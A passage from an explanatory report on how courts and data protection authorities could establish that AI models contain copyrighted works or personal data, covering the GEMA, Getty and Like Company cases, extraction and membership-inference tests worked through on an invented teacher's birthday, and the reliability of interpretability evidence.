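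Chance could explain the resemblances in the Suno case more easily than it could with "Über den Wolken". Each additional attempt is another opportunity for a chance resemblance, and the lyrics that GEMA supplied limit the rhythms that fit them. To judge how much this matters, a tester could give the model lyrics from songs it was not trained on and count how often its output comes equally close to the real tune. The Suno judgment also adds little independent support to the OpenAI one, since the same chamber wrote both.

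### Getty's photographs in London

On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London rejected most of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's complaint about the training failed because the agency had no strong evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (UK Human Rights Blog, *AI sued by image library for intellectual property infringement in training models*, 2025). That left Getty to argue that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy", which the law prohibits importing or dealing in.

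Justice Joanna Smith accepted that training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights. But she wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Many people have taken this as the opposite of the Munich judgment. Guadamuz calls it a huge point of disagreement.

However, Getty had never claimed that the model stored its photographs. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal* explains that Getty argued instead that an article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, even if it contains nothing of the original. The judge rejected this argument because she thought an infringing copy must actually be a copy.

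According to Haviv, the London court relied heavily on testimony from technical experts, and the Munich court on computer science research. Expert evidence is most informative when the other side has a reason to challenge it. Getty's case did not depend on finding photographs in the weights, so Getty had little reason to use extraction tests to challenge the experts on that point. The London judge's statement is therefore weak evidence about image generators in general, and even weaker evidence about language models.

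Both courts could be right about the facts, since one language model may have memorized the lyrics of nine popular songs while an image generator retained none of a particular agency's photographs. The judges also answered different questions. The Munich court decided whether the lyrics were in the weights, while the London court decided whether a model has to contain a work to be an infringing copy of it.

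Some disagreement remains, because the Munich judges treated the ability to regenerate a text as a way of fixing it in the weights, while a British judge might require something closer to ordinary storage. But the Getty judgment would not prevent a British court from finding a copy in a model that reproduces a song on request.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she thought the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching effects, including for ordinary software, and that no British court had considered it in this context. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

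If Getty wins, a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy even if it retained nothing from its training data. The ruling would not show that Stable Diffusion contains any photographs, but it would make that question less important. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that such a ruling might affect only the version that people in the United Kingdom can download. The web version runs on servers in other countries, so nobody imports its weights. If Getty loses, the requirement that a copy contain the work will probably stand, and a later claimant will have to argue about what a model contains.

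### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which could give national courts a common answer, has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that drew on the company's news articles. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

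Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised them not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He regarded the questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and because he thought training was not an "online use" of the articles, which is what EU law lets press publishers control.

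He discussed them anyway, in case the judges disagreed, and concluded that the data-mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that the exception does not cover training if memorization is unavoidable. His conclusion fits better with the Munich decision itself, which was about nine memorized texts. The court accepted there that developers may prepare training data under the exception.

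The full text of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has a passage headed "The trained model in itself", within a part whose heading describes the use of works for training as involving acts of reproduction. Neither heading settles whether a finished model is a copy, because the reproduction could be the copying a developer does while preparing the data. The press release gives no conclusion on the point. Szpunar's view of the model would have limited authority in any case, because an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

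The Munich court has already cited one of his earlier opinions, written in 2018 in a case about music sampling, for the principle that a reproduction is a fixation of a work.

The relevant part of the new opinion, in Szpunar's view, concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while answering a question. He thought an answer could infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reused an article's wording, to the point that readers no longer needed the original. It would also matter whether Gemini had obtained the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. Because this wording comes from a website, not the model's weights, a ruling on it would not settle the Munich dispute. If the judges follow his advice, the German appeal court will have to decide about the weights without guidance from this case, or refer its own questions to the EU Court of Justice.

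### American courts

When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized, although they counted more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Some early claimants made the broader argument that a model is a "derivative work", a category that includes translations and film adaptations, simply because its developer trained it on their works. Judges dismissed this claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025).

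Those decisions fit the technical evidence fairly well. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, retained almost nothing of Kadrey's own novel. But the decisions do not rule out a claim by someone whose book the model can reproduce.

The better-known American rulings are about fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. In *Kadrey* and in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, judges held that copying books to train a language model was fair use, though the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge ruled against the developer of a legal research tool because it was building a competing product. All three cases concerned copies that the developers admitted making for training. A developer that wins on those copies could still face a separate claim about its weights. *Bartz* is unlikely to show how a court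 would decide such a claim, since it ended in July 2026 with a settlement that SKW Schwarz puts at about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books.

Claims about outputs have had more success. In 2025, a New York court let the *New York Times* continue its claim that outputs from OpenAI's models were too similar to its articles. Earlier, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California court had rejected the idea that every output of a model infringes the copyright in the books the model was trained on. So American judges have generally looked for a resemblance between an output and a particular work, as the Munich judges did.

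Lemley and Cooper try to predict what will happen when someone brings such evidence about the weights themselves. Courts have never had to decide whether stored information is a copy if it might or might not produce the work. They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful.

Their functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, is a prediction, not a recommendation. They call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest possible changes to the law. They disclose that Lemley used to represent the defendants in several of these cases, including *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. In an earlier essay with James Grimmelmann, Cooper (2024) took a position closer to the Munich court's, arguing that a model that has memorized training data is a copy of that data under copyright law. The Munich judges cited the essay.

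The two views lead to the same result when a work is easy to extract. A court that applied the functional test to GEMA's evidence would probably find a copy of "Über den Wolken", because the lawyers only had to ask for it. The results could differ when extraction takes effort, which the Munich court considers irrelevant but which could decide the case under the functional test. Cooper and colleagues needed an unusual decoding method to recover a whole *Harry Potter* novel, and a judge might not consider that straightforward even if an expert did.

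A functional test also needs a rule about what to examine. If a judge tests the chatbot, a developer could add a filter and the same weights would no longer count as a copy. Testing the weights directly avoids this, but someone then has to decide what kind of prompt and how many attempts are reasonable.

A lot of money may depend on whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on demand. Lemley told *The Atlantic* that he was not sure which is true (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026). Either could cause legal problems for a developer, but if judges decide that the model itself is an infringing copy, claimants could ask them to order its destruction.

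### From copies to personal data

Copyright protects creative expression. The Munich judges noted that single words are not a creation, but an author's choice and arrangement of them can be. Copyright does not protect facts, a point Szpunar also made about news articles. The GDPR does not require creativity, so it covers any fact about an identifiable person, however the model words it.

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot who had written each song. If the chatbot answers "Reinhard Mey" from its weights, the answer is personal data about him, but copyright doesn't cover the fact that he wrote the song. Copyright does protect the lyrics, whether or not they mention a real person.

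The following examples assume that a model reliably produces the text from its weights, and they apply the Munich court's view of what counts as a copy.

| Text that the model produces | Copy of a protected work? | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| A long passage from a recent novel about invented people | Yes | Usually not |
| A recent newspaper report on a named man's trial, word for word | Yes | Yes |
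| The facts of that report in different words | Usually not | Yes |
| A schoolteacher's date of birth | No | Yes |

Whether a model contains copies of its training data does not settle whether it holds personal data or is anonymous. A developer could remove every memorized article from its model and still leave in it what the articles reported about people.

Some of the Munich court's reasoning applies to personal data. If a model can contain lyrics as scattered numbers that nobody can read, it can contain a date of birth in the same way. The EDPB had already reached a similar conclusion about the GDPR. An authority that followed the court would not need to locate a record in the weights or explain how the model retained it. GEMA's precautions would also be useful, particularly switching off web search and not including the answer in the question.

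The court rejected chance as an explanation because the lyrics were long and complex. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a date of birth, which is short and simple, so a tester has to rule out guessing in some other way.

The Munich judgment also differs from data protection law on the effort that extraction takes. The court considered it irrelevant, but under the EDPB's test a model can be anonymous if extraction takes enough effort. A passage about a real person, memorized so faintly that nobody could realistically recover it, might therefore count as a copy in Munich and still be anonymous under the EDPB's test. Lemley and Cooper's functional test is closer to data protection law in this respect than the Munich judgment is.

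The burden of proof also differs. GEMA had to convince the court that the lyrics were in the models, and Getty never tried to show that its photographs were in Stable Diffusion. Under the GDPR, a developer that calls its model anonymous has to produce evidence that it is.

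## Which technical findings would prove that a model holds personal data?

To find that a model holds someone's personal data, an authority has to accept several separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a chatbot that gives a correct birthday may have found it on the web. A model that learned the birthday in training may give it only to someone who already has the page it came from. The table lists each claim with a test, a control (a comparison that would expose a misleading result) and the access a tester needs.

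| Claim | Test | Control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data was in the training set | Search the training data, or use membership inference | A very similar model that did not train on the data | The training data, or the model's probabilities |
| The model outputs the data | Ask in several wordings fixed in advance | The same questions about other people | Queries |
| Web search, the prompt or stored conversations did not supply it | Switch search and memory off, and keep the data out of the prompt | The same questions with search and memory on | The operator's logs, or the weights |
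| Guessing does not explain it | Rank the true value against alternatives | Similar people, and a model trained without the source | The model's probabilities, and ideally the means to retrain it |
| It relates to an identifiable person | Add or change details that single the person out | Other people with the same name | Queries, and some knowledge of the person |
| The means used are reasonably likely | Count successes per attempt, and the cost | Prompts written by someone without inside knowledge | Whatever a realistic attacker would have |

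An authority doesn't need proof that a model was trained on a particular document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference can't supply that proof for a commercial model. To show that a false alarm is unlikely, the accuser would have to know how the model would treat the document if the developer had left it out, which would require training large models without it. Comparing the document with alternative versions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that never saw her books would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews and fan pages.

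This is a serious problem for an author trying to prove that a developer used her book, but it matters much less to a teacher whose birthday is in the weights, because her complaint does not depend on which page the model learned it from.

### A complaint about a date of birth

Anna Lindner, the invented teacher from Graz, was born on 14 March 1983. Her school put the date on its staff page, and a club newsletter repeated it. She complains to the data protection authority that a chatbot gives out her birthday, and attaches a screenshot. The developer has published the weights of the chatbot's model, so the authority can run the model itself. All the numbers in this example are invented.

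The screenshot shows the chatbot's answer but not where the date came from. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise investigators to first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. The full text that the software passed to the model, including any search results, is usually lost unless the operator logged it. The operator may also replace the model without telling anyone. The authority therefore asks at once for the logs and the exact model version. The logs show that the chatbot searched the web and pasted the school's page into the prompt. Anna may have a claim over that answer, but the screenshot provides no evidence about whether the model's weights contain the date.

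The authority next runs the model with no web search and no stored conversations. It uses ten wordings of the question, fixed in advance, each with Anna's name and school but no part of the date, and collects 20 answers to each. The model gives 14 March 1983 in 46 of the 200 answers. The next most common date, 1 January 1983, appears nine times. The date could only have come from the weights, though the model could still have guessed it.

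If the date had never appeared, the authority would have had no evidence that the weights hold it, but it could not have concluded that they don't.

The 46 correct answers are little stronger evidence that the model learned her date of birth than one correct answer would be. A model that has learned nothing about someone may still produce one date for her name and keep repeating it. If it could infer her birth year and picked an arbitrary day, it would have a 1 in 365 chance of picking the right one, and would then repeat it. The repetition does show how easily a user can get the date.

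#### Ranking the date against alternatives

The authority then calculates how probable the model finds each of the 365 dates in 1983, combining the ten wordings into one score per date. This is a simpler relative of Staufer's WikiMem test. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for rankings of this kind. If chance picks the true value from N equally likely values, and the model has learned nothing that depends on that choice, then

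chance that the true value ranks among the top k ≤ k / N

because only k values can fit in the top k places, whatever odd preferences the model has. Anna's date comes first, so the limit is 1/365, or about 0.3%. Birthdays are only roughly random, since hospitals schedule fewer births on holidays and some parents name a child after the saint of the day. On the other hand, comparing only dates in 1983 is cautious, because it assumes that the model could work out the year.

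The limit applies to a single ranking. If the authority had ranked the dates separately for each wording and reported only the best result, the chance of a false alarm could have been as high as 10/365, or 2.7%. The authority also cannot multiply the odds from the ranking by the odds from the queries, because a model that happened to favour 14 March by chance would produce both results.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how the complaint came about. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a model for their own birthday with search off, and the model can infer their birth years but nothing more. The model's top-ranked date will be correct by luck for about 274 of them, and those are the people most likely to complain. In their cases, a first place among 365 dates would prove very little. It proves more in Anna's case, because the date that prompted her complaint came from a web search.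 An authority that is unsure can test a second detail that the complainant has not yet tried, such as her three-digit office extension. If that also came first, among 1,000 possibilities, the probability of both results occurring by luck would be 1 in 365,000.

#### Testing similar people

The authority repeats the ranking for 100 other Austrian teachers who have agreed to take part and whose birthdays the developer can't find in its training data. It compares each teacher's true birthday with the other dates in the same year. None of the true birthdays ranks first, as expected from guessing. If 30 had ranked first, then probably either the test was revealing the dates or the developer's search had missed something, and Anna's result would mean little.

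The authority also checks whether the model favours 14 March 1983 for names like hers, such as "Anna Lindler", and for her colleagues at the school, and finds that it doesn't. This check matters because Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference often misclassifies data as training data when they only resemble a training example. With personal data, that training example may be about somebody else.

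Even good controls can't rule out a quirk that affects only Anna's name. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has a 50% chance of treating one particular unseen text as familiar, but no chance of doing so with any other. Tests on the other texts would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero, even though the rate for that one text is 50%.

#### Training without the source

The best way to deal with such quirks is to compare the model with one that never saw the date. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters in the same way on the same web text, but only one model in each pair also saw inserted passages. These included invented biographies with birthdays, each inserted a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted passages, so that they knew how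 many copies each model had seen.

In Anna's case, suppose the developer kept a copy of the model from before the last stage of training, and every document mentioning her birthday is in that stage's training data. The developer repeats the stage without those documents. The probability the model assigns to her birthday falls from 23% to 0.02%. For the 100 other teachers, the probability of the model's most likely date changes by at most a factor of three, so retraining alone doesn't explain the drop. This is very strong evidence that the original model learned her birthday from the documents.

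If the developer had removed only the staff page and the probability had fallen to 15%, the model would probably have learned the date from the newsletter too. If the developer had removed every known mention and the probability had not changed, the most likely explanations would be a lucky guess or a copy that the developer had missed. In that case, the authority should not uphold the complaint without more evidence.

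The comparison model needs to be trained on the same amount of data, in much the same order, or it could give a misleading result. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize a given text less well when the rest of the training set is larger, and can forget text that they saw only early in training. Meeting this requirement is realistic for a small model or a late stage of training, but rarely for a whole commercial model. An authority can reasonably decide without this comparison when the other tests agree, particularly if a second detail also ranks first.

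#### From the date to the person

Suppose there is also a dentist called Anna Lindner in Linz. When the authority asks about the dentist, the model gives 14 March 1983 in only 2% of its answers, so it links the date to the teacher and not just to the name. If it had given the date equally often for both women, the date could still have been personal data about the teacher, since anyone who knows her could connect it to her.

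The means are plainly realistic. Someone who asks ten ordinary questions has a 93% chance of seeing the date at least once, and could pick it out because it comes up more often than any other date. The authority can therefore conclude that this version of the model holds personal data about Anna.

That conclusion would be harder to justify if her date had ranked first but had a probability of one in ten million, since hardly anyone could then extract it or recognise it among the wrong dates.

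### Why a clean test proves less

A single sound positive result, like Anna's, shows that a model holds some personal data. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim that the model holds no personal data about anyone in the training data. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, tells developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that a few quick prompts can demonstrate memorization but can't rule it out.

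Suppose a developer chooses 3,000 people at random from a million in its training data, tests each of them once and never extracts anything. If the test would succeed for a share p of the million, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. With p at 0.1%,

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the test would succeed for less than about 0.1% of the million people, which could still be as many as 1,000. If the model held only one person's data, the developer would have to test 950,000 people to have a 95% chance of including that person.

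The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Asking 30 questions about each of 100 people makes 3,000 queries, but if the answers about each person tend to agree, they count as closer to 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

The 0.1% applies only to the attack the developer tried. If that attack finds only one in ten of the people whose data the model holds, the limit rises from 1,000 people to 10,000. A developer could estimate how much an attack misses by planting invented biographies in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did, and counting how many the attack recovers. If an attack missed biographies planted 50 times, its failure to find real people's data would be weak evidence that the model doesn't hold any. But this check can't measure what future methods will find.

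Testing alone therefore can't establish that a large model is anonymous. The developer also needs reasons to expect that untried attacks would fail, such as training data without identifying details or a strong differential privacy guarantee. The CNIL lists warning signs, such as exact birth dates or unusual individuals in the training data, but says their absence doesn't prove anonymity either.

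A positive result doesn't show how much else the model holds. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on coded medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the model's original web training, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can then stop testing and assume the reports are just as easy to extract, or run more advanced attacks to find out how exposed they are. The GDPR applies to the model either way, but the hospital may need much stronger safeguards if the medical data can be extracted.

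If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer had declared anonymous, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. The CNIL says a developer is not necessarily at fault if it had tested the model properly and an unforeseeable new method made the extraction possible. This is fair to careful developers and gives them a reason to keep good records of their tests.

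### When to look inside the model

Anna's case required the model's probabilities but no study of its internal activity. White-box access becomes more important when a filter hides the model's answers. If a hosted chatbot refuses all questions about birthdays, its refusals don't show whether the weights contain them. An authority with access to the model behind the filter could still rank the 365 dates by probability, as in Anna's case.

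An investigator who sees only outputs may not be able to tell where an answer came from. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that begins to recommend a fraudulent product. A regulator can show that the assistant behaves badly, but not whether the cause is in the model or in the text given to it. The firm that runs the assistant can check its logs and stored documents, but only the developer can examine the weights and training data.

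Internal evidence can also help test a developer's claim that it has erased someone's data. If testers could recover Anna's date without supplying it, by intervening in the model's activity or briefly training the model on unrelated text, the developer would only have suppressed the date.

Telling recall from guessing is harder. Researchers could change a small part of the model and check whether Anna's true date became less likely while her colleagues' dates and the model's other guesses stayed the same. Even then, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating findings from inside a model as indications, not automatic proof of a cause. A comparison model, where one exists, provides a more direct test.

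### Who can demand access?

Anna can question a chatbot herself, and with help she could run a model whose weights are published. If the model exists only on a company's servers, she has to rely on the data protection authority. The GDPR lets national authorities audit a controller, order it to provide any information they need, and access personal data and all other information necessary for their work. They can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to procedural law.

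These powers aren't limited to personal data, so a developer should not be able to withhold its weights on the ground that nobody has yet proved they contain personal data, when the authority needs the weights to find out. The developer could still argue that less intrusive access would be enough. It is also doubtful that a power to obtain information lets an authority make a company train a comparison model. But a developer that claims its model is anonymous without good evidence risks losing on the burden of proof.

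Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a separate power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and lets it inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare a model for particular tests.

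But according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of the provision, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model only to check compliance with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, not to enforce data protection law. In compliance cases, it must first find that the information it has gathered is insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers risk fines if they refuse access. A complaint about one teacher's birthday would hardly justify such an evaluation. Evidence from an evaluation might be relevant to her complaint, but rules on business secrets could stop the Commission from disclosing it, so her national authority would be unwise to rely on getting it.

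National authorities also need software and expertise. In June 2025, the CNIL began PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with France's cybersecurity agency, the state's digital expertise centre PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The 18-month project aims to build a shared software library for testing whether people can extract training data from models or identify individuals. According to the CNIL's *PANAME*, researchers' existing code often needs a lot of work before companies can use it, and no common framework exists for such tests.

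The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers, sets out plans for trials from April 2026 and publication of the library that autumn. The partners asked applicants whether they could provide only a model's outputs or also internal values, such as the scores behind its predictions, and whether they could supply comparison models. The planned tests include membership inference, reconstruction of training data, and attribute inference, in which a tester tries different values for a missing detail and compares the model's confidence in each. In the call's example, a tester knows someone's age, sex and postcode and tries incomes of €20,000 and €80,000. If the model responds much more confidently to €80,000, this suggests that it is the true figure, though the tester would have to repeat the test with similar people to rule out a general pattern.

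A common library would make it easier to compare results and repeat a developer's tests. A test that finds no personal data would still not be conclusive, because the library can contain only known attacks. This is another reason for the manual audits that Desfontaines recommends. The CNIL also required volunteers in the trial not to make decisions about individuals based on the results, so Anna's authority would need to run its own tests.

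If those tests succeed, other models may hold Anna's birthday too, because developers often fine-tune or combine published models and release the result. CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced an improved version of Genmod, a public tool that traces which open models derive from which. An authority could use it to find models derived from the original, but would have to test each one, since later training may have weakened or removed what the original learned.

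## Would evidence from inside a model withstand challenge?

In the Anna Lindner example, the authority could uphold her complaint without explaining how the model had retained her date of birth. Suppose its expert had also testified that one group of connections in the middle layers holds the date. The developer would hire its own expert, who might examine the same model and name different connections.

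A reasonable standard for evidence from inside a model is that two competent examiners, working separately, should reach the same conclusion using a method with a known error rate. They should also be able to show that they examined the model in dispute. American federal judges ask similar questions under the Daubert criteria. They consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies these criteria to hidden marks in AI-generated content. The criteria don't bind European authorities, but a developer could raise the same objections in Europe.

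Experts can use a model's weights without interpreting them. If two experts calculate the probability that the model assigns to Anna's birthday after the same prompt, they should get nearly the same number. They are much more likely to disagree about which components produce the date.

### Thousands of analyses of one model

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A provider might do this by filing a circuit, the small set of connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether a second analyst would file a compatible circuit.

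The test used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and one task: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Software searched for a circuit among the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, taking every option from published work:

- how to score the importance of each connection (seven methods, one of which crashed);
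- what to put in place of a connection's normal activity when disabling it (seven options);
- which altered sentences to take replacement activity from (four options, where relevant);
- how to measure a circuit's success (four measures);
- which threshold to use in fixing the circuit's size (three levels);
- how to word the prompts (two versions);
- which random sample of prompts to use (five samples).

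This left 15,840 working combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two different combinations lead to different statements. If N combinations produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

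flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers and many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from late layers and few components. An authority that received both statements would have contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in the same model. The circuits differed even more, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their connections.

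Standardising the measure of success, the single choice that mattered most, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. When Mahale left the number of components out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen circuits. The method therefore finds some real structure, but not reliably enough for two analysts to agree.

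Mahale proposes a decision rule for regulators. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, runs them and reports how often the most common statement occurs. The statement is fit to file only if

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the required shares are 95%, 90% and 80%, so 41.1% fails all of them. Even the simplest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

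The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the share depends on which settings are on the list, and an expert could add settings that favour the desired answer. In Mahale's results, 52% of the combinations that produced a circuit used the same measure of success, because most circuits failed the other three.

Agreement among circuits doesn't prove a statement is true, either. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, but randomly chosen circuits of those sizes also agreed perfectly with each other. A regulator that adopted the rule should therefore require the same analysis of random circuits, and reject a statement if the random circuits agree just as well.

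### Does this apply to memorized data?

Mahale studied one small model and one task that involves no memorized text. A planned repeat of the study on Pythia 160M had not been run as of August 2026, so nobody knows whether the figures hold for larger models.

Claims about where a model keeps a memorized passage probably have the same weakness. Lasy and colleagues' circuits for recited passages worked or failed depending on what replaced the model's normal activity, which is one of the seven choices Mahale varied. Long passages add another difficulty because researchers still struggle to summarise computations that unfold over many tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An expert who testified that a particular circuit holds a page of a novel would be easy to challenge.

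The result doesn't undermine the claim that the model contains the page. Experts can disagree about the circuit and still agree that the model writes out the page when neither the prompt nor a web search supplies it. The Munich court likewise found song lyrics in OpenAI's models without deciding how memorization works.

### Different accounts of the same answer

Experts would still disagree on some points even if they used identical settings, because different explanations of how a model works internally can predict exactly the same answers. Suppose a model always gives Anna's correct birthday. It might retrieve the date while processing her name or just before it answers, or it might be able to do either. In this simplified example, an expert can disable each route separately.

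| How the model retrieves the date | Nothing disabled | Route at her name disabled | Route before the answer disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at her name | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Only before the answer | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Either route is enough | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

All three accounts predict a correct answer when nothing is disabled. Asking the model a million more questions would only add evidence of that kind, which can't tell the accounts apart. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, express the problem in terms of probability. If O is everything an investigator observes and Z is the hidden account, then

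P(O, Z) = P(O) × P(Z | O)

Without further assumptions, P(O), the probability of the observations, is compatible with any values of P(Z | O), the probability of each account given those observations. So we can't identify the right account from the model's answers alone, even if we know them perfectly. We also need a different kind of evidence, or a good reason to rule out some accounts.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. Disabling each route in turn, and then both together, distinguishes all three accounts in the table. An expert who disabled only one route at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters, because if either route is enough, the model still gives the answer in both tests. This is a realistic danger, since Nief and colleagues found that either of two positions was enough for some of their models and sentences.

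In real models, the possible routes aren't known in advance, and even perfect results from interventions can fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total.

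Méloux and colleagues also tried two procedures for computing XOR and checked whether changing the network's internal values had the effects expected under each procedure. Both passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 ways in total. The number of explanations grew quickly in larger networks but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but see no reason to assume that the problem disappears in larger models.

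One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If an operator can use one of several explanations to stop a model from giving out Anna's birthday without damaging its other answers, it may not matter that other explanations exist. This is a good reason to use the explanation in engineering, but it doesn't entitle an expert to tell a court that the date is in one particular place in the model.

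All three accounts in the table also agree that the date is in the weights. None of them covers a repeated lucky guess, which the authority ruled out in Anna's case by using a comparison model. Disabling parts of the model might not have ruled it out, because a guess also has causes inside the model.

### Results from untrained networks

Internal methods can also find patterns that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent task-related brain activity because the researchers had deliberately omitted a correction for the large number of comparisons.

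The paper reports a similar result for an untrained language model, whose weights were still random. A simple probe, given 300 sentences from film reviews, had some success in telling positive reviews from negative ones. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some false results of this kind, but others are large enough to remain. The paper also cites studies in which methods based on interventions produced plausible explanations of random networks.

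The obvious control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same design. For memorized data, a trained model that never saw the data is an even better control. If an expert's probe also "finds" Anna's birthday in that model, the probe is picking up something other than memorized data.

### Evidence from the wrong case

A sound analysis can still mislead if the person writing the report misuses it. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied this with AI-written reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, wrote the reports. For some, it also received internal evidence about how another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, such as labelled features and lists of words that Gemma's activity pointed towards.

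In one version of the test, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage. The writer still cited it almost as often, averaging 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13 for the right evidence. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 for misuse of evidence, and this version averaged 5.00, the worst possible score.

Many of these reports were still largely correct, because the writer could read the passage itself. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 out of 5 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would probably have accepted most of the 39.

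When writers received internal evidence from the right passage, the average misuse score was 2.50. It fell to 2.13 when they also received quotations from the passage and notes on the issues it raised. Reports based on the quotations and notes alone scored 1.00, so adding internal evidence to them increased misuse. Yoo did not test whether the quotations and notes would reduce misuse by a writer who had received evidence from the wrong case.

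The study used one small AI model as its writer, and a stronger model or a human expert might do better. It also looked at how policies are interpreted, not at memorized data. But an authority that uses AI to draft technical reports could easily copy the study's control by occasionally inserting evidence about a different model and checking whether the draft changes.

### Proving which model the experts examined

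Experts can settle a dispute only if they examine the right model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend calculating a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, then signing the hash and recording everyone who handles the file. If two experts' hashes match, they know they have the same weights. Experts should also record their software and hardware, since small numerical differences between computers may change whether a model recites a passage.

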